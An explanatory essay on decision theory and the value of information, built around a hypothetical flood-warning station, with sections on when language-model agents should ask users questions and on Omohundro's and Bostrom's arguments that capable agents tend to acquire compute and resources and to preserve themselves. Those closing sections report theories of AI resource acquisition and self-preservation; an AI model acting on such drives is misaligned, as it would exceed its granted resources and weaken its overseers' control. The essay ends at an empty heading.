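# How an agent should weigh new knowledge against the knowledge and infrastructure it already has

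## What the conflict is and the ideas needed to follow it

An agent with almost any goal will usually do better with more knowledge and with more money, storage and equipment. But learning uses up resources, and gathering resources sometimes destroys things worth learning about, so the agent has to weigh one against the other. Laboratories, libraries and governments face this problem as much as machines do. Most of the tools for thinking about it come from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty.

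Suppose an agent runs a research station beside a river and must warn the town downstream of floods. The station has 100 terabytes of storage. Old records (sixty years of gauge readings, aerial photographs and field notes) take up 70, current data and forecasting programs take up 25, and 5 are free. The station also has some computers and a budget of $100,000 a year. A disused mill stands next to the computer room, and nobody has studied the layers of silt that floods left under its floor over several centuries.

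The agent can run a new survey of the riverbed, which costs $30,000 and produces 20 terabytes of data. It can overwrite part of the archive. It can buy more storage, which costs $10,000 for 20 terabytes. Or it can clear out the mill, including the silt, and house more computers there.

### Three conflicts

Suppose the station has plenty of room for the survey data. The survey still costs $30,000, which the station can no longer spend on repairing gauges or putting up sirens in the town. Learning here conflicts with other uses of the agent's resources, though the agent loses none of its existing knowledge. The same conflict arises when learning uses staff time or processing power.

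The survey needs 20 terabytes of storage and only 5 are free, so the agent must erase 15 terabytes unless it buys more drives. New knowledge then competes with old knowledge for space. Even a perfect survey can leave the station worse at forecasting floods if the erased records mattered more than the new ones. Buying drives turns the conflict over space back into one over money, which is probably why people confuse the two. But money can't solve the shortage of space when no storage is for sale or when it would arrive too late.

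By clearing the mill, the agent would gain resources but lose a source of future knowledge. Every file in the archive would survive, but the silt would be gone, along with whatever the station might have learned from it next year, or in thirty years with better instruments. The agent can't simply check what it would be losing, because nobody has studied the silt yet. Clearing is also irreversible, meaning that the agent could not undo its effects with any resources available to it. Overwriting the only copy of a gauge reading from 1961 is irreversible too, but the station at least had the chance to read it first and keep a summary.

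A single project can involve all of these. An agent might clear the mill to make room for computers, use the computers to process a survey, and replace the old photographs with the survey data. It could judge one of those trades well and another badly.

Statisticians worked out how to value an observation before making it, and that work became part of decision theory. Economists who study preservation added the idea of quasi-option value, the value of what people will later learn about a thing if they preserve it. Since the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), writers on artificial intelligence have argued over whether self-improving machines with very different goals would all tend to gather resources and guard what they have.

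### Agents, goals and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines an agent as an entity that can deliberate and act, usually an individual person. At the station, the agent could be a director, a committee or a computer program. The theory requires only that the agent has preferences about outcomes and beliefs about what its actions will lead to.

A utility function represents those preferences by giving each outcome a number. Suppose the station could have no working flood forecast next year, a forecast that gives six hours' warning, or one that gives a full day's. The worst outcome is assigned 0 and the best 100. To place the six-hour forecast between them, the agent considers a gamble that yields the full-day forecast with some probability and no forecast otherwise. It then finds the probability at which it is indifferent between the gamble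 and having the six-hour forecast for certain. If that probability is 3/4, the six-hour forecast has a utility of 75. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this method to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The end points are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale, but the relative sizes of the gaps are not. The agent needs them to decide how much risk to accept for a chance at the better forecast, which it could not do from a ranking alone.

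The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the agent could rebuild its forecasting model around the new survey, with a 70% chance of a full-day forecast (utility 100) and a 30% chance of a failure that leaves the town with no forecast (utility 0). The expected utility of rebuilding is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. The present model reliably gives a six-hour forecast, which has a utility of 75, so the agent keeps it. If the chance of success were 80%, rebuilding would have an expected utility of 80 and the agent would go ahead.

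The philosopher Johanna Thoma points out that if the utility function expresses an agent's ends, maximising its expectation looks like a natural demand of instrumental rationality, or choosing good means to those ends. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes expected utility theory as the standard account of rationality in artificial intelligence, and stresses that utilities and beliefs are specific to each agent. Two stations with the same river and instruments could therefore choose differently without either making a mistake.

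Real agents may not fit the theory. Omohundro argues in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* that a self-improving system keeps removing the flaws that waste its resources until it behaves as an expected-utility maximiser. Christian Tarsney adopts the same model in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), but he calls it a substantive assumption and is sceptical of the argument that optimisation must produce such agents. It is safest to treat expected utility as a standard for what an agent should do given its goals, and to leave open how closely any actual system meets it.

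A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. The station's final goal is timely flood warnings, and its utility function ranks outcomes by that alone. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. For example, the station has reason to want free disk space only because it helps the station issue timely warnings.

Tarsney makes this precise with decision trees, diagrams in which an agent's choices and chance events branch out towards final outcomes. The agent values a situation by the expected utility of the best plan available from there. If the station's best plan has an expected utility of 78 after buying 20 terabytes of storage and 76 without buying it, the agent prefers the situation with more storage by 2 points. The 78 already includes the cost of the drives, because the agent would carry out that plan with $10,000 less.

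Knowledge is usually an instrumental goal in the same sense. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) expects agents with many different final goals to value information as a means, but he adds that an agent may prefer to know less when knowledge requires too much time, storage or processing. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it now needs less.

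### Beliefs and entropy

Omohundro's model keeps an agent's beliefs separate from its utility function, so a survey can change what the station expects to happen but not the station's purpose.

A prior belief is the probability an agent gives a claim before an observation, and a posterior belief is the probability it gives the claim afterwards. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the river's main channel has moved since the last survey. It can send out a boat with sonar, which indicates a move 80% of the time if the channel has moved and 20% of the time if it hasn't.

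Bayes' rule gives the posterior. A true report of a move has probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and a false one has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the two are equally likely. The agent's belief that the channel has moved should therefore rise from 20% to 50% if the sonar reports a move, and fall to about 6% if it reports no move.

Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is, in bits. For a question with several possible answers, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each answer and the sum runs over all of them. A yes-or-no question at even odds has an entropy of 1 bit, and a question whose answer the agent already knows has an entropy of 0. The station's prior belief about the channel has an entropy of 0.72 bits. A report of no move lowers that to 0.32 bits, but a report of a move raises it to 1 bit, leaving the agent less certain than before, because it had thought a move unlikely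 and now thinks it as likely as not.

On average, though, entropy falls. The sonar reports a move with probability 0.32 and no move with probability 0.68, so the expected entropy after the boat trip is 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 0.32, or about 0.54 bits. This is 0.18 bits less than before the trip, and that difference is the expected information gain. Information gain measures how far an observation moves an agent's beliefs, whether or not the change is useful.

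These bits are easy to confuse with bits of storage on a disk. If the sonar recording fills 2 terabytes, it takes up 16 trillion bits of storage, but the agent can still expect to gain less than a fifth of a bit from it on the question of the channel. The recording might settle other questions. The agent can estimate the cost of storing the recording from its size, but can infer very little about how much there is to learn from it.

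### Why two means to one end can conflict

The station has reason to keep its old photographs and to run the survey, but its disks can't hold both sets of records. The conflict comes from limited disk space, not from a flaw in the agent. Both sets of records serve the same purpose, better flood warnings, so the agent can compare them by how much each improves those warnings.

Suppose that keeping 15 terabytes of photographs adds 2 points of expected utility, and that a survey adds 5 after accounting for the other resources it uses. The agent should overwrite the photographs with the survey data, for a net gain of 3 points. If the photographs added 6 points instead, the agent should keep them and forgo the survey. The agent's final goal determines the relative value of the two, and in the first case the survey is worth two and a half times as much as the photographs.

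The rate varies. A second survey of the same riverbed would probably add less than the first, and the last surviving photographs of a bend in the river may matter more than the thousandth set. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the general rule that an agent should keep shifting a resource between uses, including storage between memories, until a little more of it would add the same expected utility in every use.

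If learning were free, the agent would have nothing to weigh. Tarsney observes that free information never removes an option, because the agent can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. This no longer holds when the survey overwrites the photographs. Overwriting rules out every plan that depends on the photographs and allows plans that depend on the survey, so each situation has possibilities the other lacks. An outsider who knew nothing about the station's final goal could not say in general which situation it should prefer.

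Preferences are really inconsistent when they form a circle. Imagine that the station's one spare room holds paper records, and that the agent prefers a survey laboratory to paper records, computers to the laboratory, and paper records to computers. It pays movers $1,000 for each change. After three changes, each of which it preferred, the room holds paper records again and the agent is $3,000 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump, and they usually conclude that no set of utilities could represent such preferences and that the agent should revise them. Bostrom is less strict about the related case of incoherent probabilities, because an agent may lose little by keeping them if it never meets anyone ready to exploit them.

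Conflict between two final goals is harder to settle. Suppose the agent also wanted to preserve the mill for its own sake, as a historic building. It could not then work out from facts about floods how many hours of warning the mill is worth. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, proposes a utility function that gives each goal a weight, using the example of a machine that is to play both chess and checkers. *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (2017), however, argues that some fundamental desires allow a compromise but no true reconciliation, and that such conflict can even make an autonomous system more stable.

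Part of the disagreement is about whether an agent must be able to compare everything with everything else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that requirement is more convincing for similar options, such as investment portfolios, than for very different goods, such as teaching two people to read and helping two others live to sixty. Photographs and surveys that serve one final goal are closer to the portfolios, because the agent knows what they are supposed to contribute to, even though it may be unsure what each will contribute.

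### When knowledge is the final goal

So far, the station has wanted knowledge only for the sake of flood warnings. A survey that could never change a decision would then be worth nothing to it, however much the survey revealed. Bostrom notes that the usual way of valuing information has this consequence, and that it assumes, perhaps falsely, that knowledge has no value for its own sake.

If the agent's final goal is instead to understand the river, it values the same things differently. Suppose the survey would also show which insects live in the riverbed. The flood forecaster would value that knowledge only for its bearing on floods, but now it counts directly. Sirens in the town matter only if they help keep the station's funding. Computers still matter, but only for what the agent can learn with them, so clearing the mill would trade one kind of knowledge for another.

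The limits on money and disk space remain, so the agent still needs a rate of exchange. It also needs a more exact goal than "knowledge", because it might value either finding things out or having a lasting record of what it has found. The difference matters once the agent has read a file and wants the disk space back. A knowledge-seeking agent, meaning one whose final goal is information gain, values finding things out, so what it would do with the archive and the silt depends on how much it could still learn from them.

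## What new information is worth

Suppose the station can dig a relief channel to carry floodwater around the town. If the ground along the route is firm, the channel will hold and is worth 100 points of utility. If the ground is soft, the banks will collapse and the agent will lose 60. The agent thinks the two are equally likely. Digging has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20, and leaving the land alone has 0, so an agent that had to decide today should dig.

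An agent might do better by gathering information before it decides. The value of information is how much the agent's expected utility rises if it decides after an observation instead of before it. Agents with very different final goals may all want information, but the value of a particular observation depends on the decision the agent faces.

### Perfect and imperfect information

Imagine an observation that would settle for certain whether the ground is firm. Half the time the agent would learn that it is firm, dig, and gain 100. The other half it would learn that the ground is soft and leave it alone, for 0. Its expected utility would be 50 instead of 20, so perfect information is worth 30. In general,

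value of perfect information = E[maxₐ U(a, s)] − maxₐ E[U(a, s)]

where a is an option, s is the true state of the world, U is utility, E is the average over the agent's beliefs about s, and maxₐ picks the best option. In the first term the agent learns the state and then chooses. In the second it chooses once, for all states together. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, describes the difference as the loss from having to decide before the state is known. It is also a ceiling, since no test of the ground, however good, can be worth more than 30 to this agent.

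Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a drilling test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever kind of ground is there. It will give a firm result half the time, and after one the agent should be 80% confident of firm ground. Digging is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 68. After a soft result digging is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 60 = −28, so the agent should leave the land alone. Deciding after the test has an expected utility of 0.5 × 68 + 0.5 × 0 = 34, and the test is worth 34 − 20 = 14. The formula is

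value of a test = Σₖ P(k) maxₐ E[U(a, s) | k] − maxₐ E[U(a, s)]

where k is a possible result and P(k) its probability.

If running the test uses up 10 points, the agent still gains 4. But suppose the station can store the drilling data only by overwriting old gauge records that are worth 6 points to it. The test now has a net value of 14 − 10 − 6 = −2, so the agent should dig without it, even though the test is as accurate as before. Running the test would be worth losing the records only if it were right more than 82.5% of the time.

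A test that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because the agent would dig whatever the result. After a soft result, it would still think there was a 40% chance of firm ground, and digging would still be worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 60 = 4. In this example, a test has value only if its accuracy is above 62.5%, because only then would the agent decide not to dig after a soft result.

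The value of information also depends on the agent's starting beliefs. If the agent were already 90% sure of firm ground, perfect information would be worth only 6 points, because it would have only a 10% chance of preventing a loss of 60. Perfect information is worth most, 37.5 points, when the chance of firm ground is 37.5% and digging and not digging have the same expected utility.

### Why free information never lowers expected utility

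In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by making a free observation before it decides. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence when one worked out properly from less evidence is just as correct. Good's answer was that the better-informed probability leads to choices with higher expected utility. The logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had proved a version that he never published.

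The drilling test shows how the proof works. The entries are expected utilities.

| | Firm result (probability 0.5) | Soft result (probability 0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig | 68 | −28 | 20 |
| Leave the land alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best in each column | 68 | 0 | 34 |

An agent that decides without the test must pick a single row, and the best it can do is a row that averages 20. An agent that runs the test can pick a row separately in each column. In every column the best entry is at least as large as the entry in the row that the uninformed agent would have picked, so the average of the best entries can't be lower than the average of that row. The argument works for any number of options and results. In symbols,

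Σₖ P(k) maxₐ E[U(a, s) | k] ≥ maxₐ Σₖ P(k) E[U(a, s) | k] = maxₐ E[U(a, s)].

The equality on the right holds because an agent that updates by Bayes' rule expects its later beliefs to average out to its present ones. In this example, its later belief is equally likely to be 80% or 20%, which averages to the 50% it started with. The inequality is a precise form of the earlier point that an agent can always ignore free information. Its two sides are equal only if one option is best whatever the result, as with the test that was right 60% of the time.

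The theorem holds on average, so a particular observation can still do harm. There is a 10% chance that the ground is firm but the test gives a soft result, so the agent forgoes a channel worth 100. There is also a 40% chance that the ground is soft and the test prevents a loss of 60. The expected gain of 24 minus the expected loss of 10 gives the 14 points found above.

Even true evidence can mislead. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out is worth only 7 on average, so staying in looks better. Then the person correctly learns that it isn't raining and goes out, but it is windy. They get 6, when they would have stayed in and got 8 if they hadn't learned this. They were still right to want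 to know, because beforehand the possible gains from learning outweighed this possible loss.

### Costs, damage and displaced records

Good assumed that making the observation doesn't reduce the agent's payoff. When it does, the agent can subtract the loss, as with the 10 points for drilling. Pettigrew adds that this loss may differ from one state of the world to another, and that the agent should also compare the observation with whatever else it could do instead. If the drilling crew could spend the day repairing gauges for a gain of 5, the agent should choose the repairs, because drilling gains only 4 even before counting any lost records.

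An observation can change the thing the agent is deciding about, even when it takes no money or effort. Skyrms illustrates this in *The Value of Knowledge* with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until they need it. When asked whether he is sure it is dry, he says he lit it a little while ago to check. The theorem assumes that the observation leaves the agent's options unchanged, but lighting the match removes the only option that mattered. Laboratories face the same problem whenever a measurement consumes the sample.

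Knowledge can also change how good an outcome is. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give the example of a friend who offers to reveal the end of a novel. That information isn't free in Good's sense, because knowing the ending would spoil the novel.

Limited storage can force an agent to replace old data with new. Pettigrew explains that Hosiasson proved something more general than Good's theorem: if two observations cost the same and the first is at least as informative as the second, the agent can't expect to do worse with the first. To be at least as informative, the first must rule out everything the second rules out, whatever the state of the world. Old records together with a drilling test are at least as informative as the records alone, but the test alone is not, because the records rule out some possibilities that it leaves open. The agent therefore can't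 use either theorem to choose between the old data and the new, and has to estimate what each is worth for the decisions it expects to make.

The agent should make that estimate for the records and the test together. The figure of 6 for the gauge records must be their value to an agent that already has the drilling data. The records might be worth very little after the drilling if they were mainly useful as evidence about the same stretch of ground, but they may keep their full value if they record past floods.

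Torsell recounts that Good pointed out that consulting one's own records is itself an observation. So the station has the same reason to read its archive before deciding as it has to drill, provided that reading uses almost no resources.

### Agents that cannot trust their later choices

Good's proof also assumes that the agent will use the information well and knows that it will. Skyrms describes a compulsive loser who updates correctly on every result but then chooses the worst available option, and so has good reason to avoid information.

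Even a less perverse agent can be better off without a test. Suppose the station's director suspects that, after drilling, the committee might mix up the results and dig after a soft result but not after a firm one. That mistake has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−28) = −14. If its probability is e, drilling first has an expected utility of 34(1 − e) − 14e = 34 − 48e. Digging at once has an expected utility of 20, so the free test stops being worthwhile when e reaches about 29%.

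An agent's beliefs can also change for the worse. Ulysses expected the sirens' song to convince him, falsely, that the rocks were safe. Skyrms counts a change of belief as learning only if the agent would endorse it now. If the agent supposes that it will later give a claim a probability of 10%, then on that supposition it should give the claim 10% now. Ulysses thought the rocks were dangerous even supposing that he would later believe they were safe, so he had reason to block the song and to stop himself from acting on it.

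Free information can also hurt an agent that is not deluded. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* describes an unmarked clock face whose single hand points to one of four positions, 1 to 4. A glance from a distance rules out only the position opposite the true one. The agent may bet on odd or even, winning 40 cents if right and losing 60 cents if wrong. Before looking, it thinks each equally likely and declines both bets. Suppose the hand is at 1. A glance leaves 1, 2 and 4 possible, so the agent becomes two-thirds confident that the position is even, bets on even, and loses. The same happens at every position, so a free glance is certain to cost the agent 60 cents.

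The agent could avoid the problem by reasoning that only a hand at 1 would leave exactly 4, 1 and 2 open. The example assumes that it can't do this because it can't tell exactly what its evidence is. Good's proof doesn't apply to such cases, since it requires a list of possible results that don't overlap. Some philosophers believe that real evidence is sometimes like the glance at the clock. More simply, an agent exploring an unknown environment may be unable to list the possible results at all.

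### Imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk

So far the agent has had exact probabilities, but it may know only that the chance of firm ground is between 30% and 60%. Perfect information is worth 30 points if the chance is 30% and 24 points if it is 60%, but 37.5 points if it is 37.5%. Iskandar proves that the lowest value always occurs at one of the extremes, while the highest may occur between them, so an agent that checks only the extremes can underestimate how much research might be worth. In his worked example, this method gives a highest value of £349, when the correct figure is £514.

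The station can still use such a range. If the agent had to give up 20 points for perfect information, the information would be worth getting at every probability the agent considers possible. If it had to give up 28, whether the information was worth getting would depend on which probability the agent assumed.

A range causes more trouble when the agent has to choose an option. Bradley and Steele describe two urns, X and Y, with ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white. A fair coin selects the urn, and the agent can bet on drawing a black marble from it, to win 3 or lose 1. The agent knows that the overall chance of black is one half, so the bet is worth 1. It can also learn, for free, which urn the coin selected. But it has no idea how the colors are divided between the urns, so whether it hears X or Y, its probability of black changes from exactly one half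 to a range from 0 to 1. The bet's value then ranges from −1 to 3.

Suppose the agent follows a cautious rule called gamma-maximin, which picks the option with the best worst-case expected utility. After learning the urn, it will refuse the bet and get 0. Without that knowledge it would take the bet, worth 1, so it will pay anything up to 1 to remain ignorant. Bradley and Steele think it irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, but they think a rational agent may have imprecise beliefs. They favour a more permissive rule that lets the agent choose any option not clearly worse than another, and they prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay for ignorance, though it sometimes allows it.

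Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, leads to a similar conflict. The agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For a cautious agent, r(p) might be p². Digging the channel is then worth −60 + 160 × 0.5² = −20, so this agent wouldn't dig without a test. If it could run the 80% test for free and dig only after a firm result, it would have a 40% chance of gaining 100, a 50% chance of 0 and a 10% chance of losing 60. That plan is worth −60 + 60 × 0.9² + 100 × 0.4² = 4.6, so the agent would welcome the free test but wouldn't pay 10 for it.

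Other free tests it would refuse. Ye gives an example with the same function r and three possible states:

| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (probability 1/3) | State 3 (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery B | −1 | 4 | 0 |

Initially, lottery A has a risk-weighted value of 0.28 and lottery B 0.14, so the agent prefers A. If it learned that state 3 was false, A's value would rise to 1.11 and B's to 1.22, and the agent would switch to B. If it learned that state 3 was true, it would get 0 from either lottery. Finding out about state 3 before choosing therefore gives the same payoffs as lottery B. Because the agent already values A more than B, it prefers not to find out.

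Buchak's *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) argues that looking for more evidence isn't instrumentally rational when the gains from good evidence don't offset the risk of misleading evidence. *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* further argues that, if this kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can even be commendable from the standpoint of accurate belief.

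Gamma-maximin and risk-weighted utility both violate what the statistician Leonard Savage called the Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, an agent that would prefer A to B on learning that a claim is true, and also on learning that it is false, should already prefer A to B. Expected utility theory satisfies the principle, and Pettigrew uses the principle to prove Good's theorem a second way. The rival theories can lead an agent to refuse free evidence. Some philosophers count this against the theories, while others conclude that free evidence isn't always valuable.

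Ye tries to avoid the choice by arguing that more informative evidence never makes an agent worse off if the agent is certain to follow the plan that looked best beforehand. In the lottery example, the agent would learn whether state 3 is true and take lottery A regardless. This works, but if the agent learned that state 3 is false, it would have to pass over a lottery it now preferred. If it doubted it could do that, it would be no better off than Ulysses.

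### Rivals and predictors

The theorem also assumes that making the observation doesn't change the probabilities of the states that matter to the agent. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) points out that this assumption often fails in games with several players, where extra information can lower expected utility.

Suppose the station must buy the land for the channel. If the owner knows that the station hasn't drilled, he asks for 5 points, and the agent buys and digs, for an expected utility of 20 − 5 = 15. If he sees the station drilling, he reasons that it would only come back to buy after a firm result, and raises his price to 60. The agent then buys only after a firm result, for an expected utility of 0.5 × (68 − 60) = 4. The test is free, so the loss of 11 points comes entirely from the owner knowing about it. If the station had drilled in secret, the agent would have bought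 at 5 after a firm result, for an expected utility of 0.5 × (68 − 5) = 31.5.

Skyrms describes a related case. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a good predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. Under evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act partly by what it indicates about the world, the agent should take only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. If someone offers this agent a free look inside the opaque box before it chooses, it refuses. After looking, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and being an agent that takes both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. An agent that considers only what its acts cause would take both boxes whether or not it looked, and has no reason to refuse.

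### Many bits of no value and one that decides

Value of information is easy to confuse with information gain. Suppose a camera could provide 10 bits by identifying which of 1,024 equally likely worm species lives along the channel's route. Those bits would be worth nothing to the flood forecaster if the channel would hold or collapse in the same way whichever species lived there. Learning whether the ground is firm provides only 1 bit but is worth 30 points.

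The two measures can also differ on a single question. The 80% drilling test has an expected information gain of 0.28 bits, about a quarter of what perfect information would provide, but it is worth 14 points, almost half of the 30 that perfect information is worth. The 60% test provides about 0.03 bits and has no value. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) finds the same with insurance. Someone whose risk is low enough that they don't buy insurance gains nothing from a slightly better estimate of that risk, because they still won't buy any.

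A little information can be worth a lot when a mistake would do great harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a town's flood siren is faulty. Replacing the siren would lose the agent 100 points, and leaving a faulty one in place would lose it 5,000. Without an inspection, the agent should leave the siren alone, because the expected loss is 50 points, half the loss from replacing it. With an inspection, the agent would replace the siren only if it was faulty, which reduces the expected loss to 1 point. The inspection is therefore worth 49 points. It provides only 0.08 bits on average, because the agent was already almost certain that the siren worked.

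Bits measure the value of information exactly when an agent's whole task is to state probabilities and its reward is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that every decision problem corresponds to a convex function of the agent's beliefs (one whose graph never curves downwards), and that every such function corresponds to some decision problem. The function gives the expected utility of acting optimally on those beliefs. For the channel, it stays at 0 until the chance of firm ground passes 37.5%, then rises in a straight line to 100. For the agent that states probabilities, it is negative entropy, so every expected bit is worth one point, whatever it is about. An agent with other things to do can use information gain as a rough guide when it doesn't yet know what decisions it will face, but it should expect to learn a lot that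 it never uses.

### Thinking as an action

An agent can also improve its choices by drawing more conclusions from what it already knows. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treat a computation as an action that uses resources and has an expected benefit. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites their work as a formal account of metareasoning, or reasoning about when to reason.

Suppose a rough calculation gives design A for the channel a value of 20 and design B a value of 18. A more careful calculation for B would give either 28 or 8, with equal probability. The agent would switch to B if the result were 28, gaining 8 points, and otherwise stay with A and gain nothing. The calculation is therefore worth 0.5 × 8 = 4 points, so the agent should run it if the time and processing it takes are worth 3 points, but not if they are worth 5. A calculation that could only change B's value to 17 or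 19 would be worth nothing, because the agent would choose A either way.

Learning by thinking alone is hard to represent in standard probability theory, which assumes that an agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for probabilities that change in this way. Skyrms shows that the theorem still applies to them if the agent's present estimate equals the average of the estimates it might reach. In the example, 28 and 8 average to 18. An agent that expected its calculations to make B look better on average should already have raised its estimate of B.

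Deciding whether a calculation is worth running also takes time and processing. The careful calculation above is worth 4 points and takes 3 points of effort, for a gain of 1. If working this out took another 2 points, the agent would have done better to go straight to design A. It could first check whether working this out was worth 2 points, but that check would also take effort and need its own justification, so an agent that insisted on justifying every step before taking it would never begin.

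An agent can deliberate for too long even when information is free. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always postpone its decision to get more free information. If it always did, it would never act. Good's theorem seems to support each postponement, but it compares deciding now with deciding after an observation, so it doesn't cover an agent that never decides. Skyrms concludes that an agent should evaluate its whole strategy for deliberating, including the risk of reaching no decision, and he suggests a time limit with a default choice at the end.

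A common way to limit the regress is to estimate the value of the next computation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. This takes little computation, but it can miss steps that are only useful together. For example, two independent drilling tests, each right 60% of the time, are worth nothing if the agent considers them one at a time. But two soft results would lower the chance of firm ground to 31%, which is enough to stop the digging, so the pair is worth 2.8 points. An agent looking only one step ahead would never run the first test. It could consider small batches of steps instead, but it would then spend more computation deciding what to compute.

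### When language-model agents should ask or keep thinking

These questions now matter in practice for language-model agents, programs that use a large language model to plan tasks and carry them out with tools. Such an agent often lacks facts that only its user knows, but asking interrupts the user. Many systems ask the user when the model's confidence or entropy crosses a threshold. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that the agent weigh how much an answer would improve its decision.

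An agent booking a flight has no idea whether the traveller wants an aisle or a window seat, but a wrong seat would bother them as much as losing £2. It is 95% sure of the date, and a wrong date would cost £400. Asking about the seat is therefore worth £1, and asking about the date is worth £20. If being interrupted bothers the traveller as much as losing £3, the agent should ask only about the date. An agent that asked about whatever it was least sure of would ask about the seat instead.

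*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) turns this into a benchmark called Ask2Decide. An agent receives a request and incomplete records, and can question an operator who knows the missing facts. A judge then evaluates its plan against the true conditions. The value of a hidden fact is the potential regret from not learning it, or how much worse the agent's plan may turn out. As controls, the benchmark includes facts that don't change the best plan, so an agent gets no credit for asking about everything. It also compares the agent's plans with the plans it makes when given complete information. This separates agents that failed to ask from agents that had the facts and planned badly, which matters because Good's theorem assumes an agent that plans well.

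The timing of a question affects its value too. An answer about the date is worth £20 before the agent buys the ticket, and much less afterwards if the ticket isn't refundable. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* notes that earlier theories all predict some such effect but don't measure it. The paper tries to measure the effect by forcing clarifications into long tasks.

Agents with long histories must also decide which of their past observations to look up. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) values each retrieval by how much it improves the next action, and proves that retrieving more never lowers that value. The proof assumes that the agent takes the best action given whatever it has retrieved. A language model that loses track of the point in a long record wouldn't meet that condition and might do better with less to read.

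*CaRT* (2025) treats asking and thinking as versions of one choice, whether to continue or to stop and answer. The model makes this choice after each question to the outside world and each step of its own reasoning. In medical diagnosis, for example, it should stop once it has enough information. CaRT trains the model to recognise that point, so it needn't calculate the value of every further step while it works. Learning when to stop happens mostly in training, and the agent avoids much of the regress. But a model that learned to stop on tasks where errors did little harm might stop too early when they do serious harm.

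## When acquiring more compute and storage serves a goal

With more storage, the station would have less need to choose between survey data and old records, and with more computers, the agent could run calculations that are now too slow to be useful. The same equipment would be useful to an agent with a different final goal, such as cataloguing insects. Some writers conclude that nearly every capable agent has a reason to acquire compute and storage. How far an agent should act on that reason depends on what it must give up.

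### Omohundro's argument

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) starts from the physical fact that all computation and physical work takes space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. The station's forecasts need a room, hours of processing, disks and electricity. An agent can't pursue a goal without using some of these resources.

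The argument also relies on an agent being able to leave a surplus unused. Suppose the station has the 100 terabytes its best plan needs, and someone gives it 20 more. It can carry out the same plan and leave the new drives in their boxes, so its expected utility can't fall.

This shows only that free resources do no harm. Omohundro gives the agent a reason to want them by adding that more resources would help it achieve almost any goal better. That is a claim about goals and the world, and it has exceptions. Suppose a program's only goal is to print today's water level once. After printing it, the program gains nothing from a second disk, unless it is uncertain whether it succeeded. Forecasting floods, proving theorems and winning chess games are more open-ended goals.

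Omohundro calls the resulting tendency the acquisition drive. By a drive, he means something a rational agent will do as a means to its goals, even if its programmer never thought of it. He expects a chess machine to try to get a spaceship, especially if it plans far ahead, because most matter and energy is in space. He says agents will follow the drive unless they are explicitly rewarded for not doing so. He suggests giving them goals with built-in limits on resource use, though he thinks the pressure to acquire more would remain.

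The step about unused surplus holds only for resources that the agent can keep or discard without giving up anything else and that don't change how others treat the agent. Drives in boxes still take up space, and somebody has to guard them. Other people may also react to what an agent owns. If the landowner from the previous section learned that the station had received an extra $50,000, he might raise his price, and the station could end up worse off than before the gift.

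Omohundro derives three more drives from the same reasoning: efficiency, self-preservation and creativity (finding new ways to turn resources into utility). An agent can often use its resources more efficiently instead of acquiring more. If the station compressed 40 terabytes of photographs into 20, it would free as much space as $10,000 of new storage would add, but it would have to use processing time whenever it opened a photograph. He expects self-improving systems to make many such trade-offs between storage and computation, including some too complicated for a human programmer to bother with.

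Bostrom's list in *The Superintelligent Will* is similar: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. He calls a goal instrumentally convergent if achieving it would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. Knowledge comes under cognitive enhancement, so the list includes both knowledge and resources, but it doesn't specify how much of one an agent should give up for the other.

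### The resource balance principle

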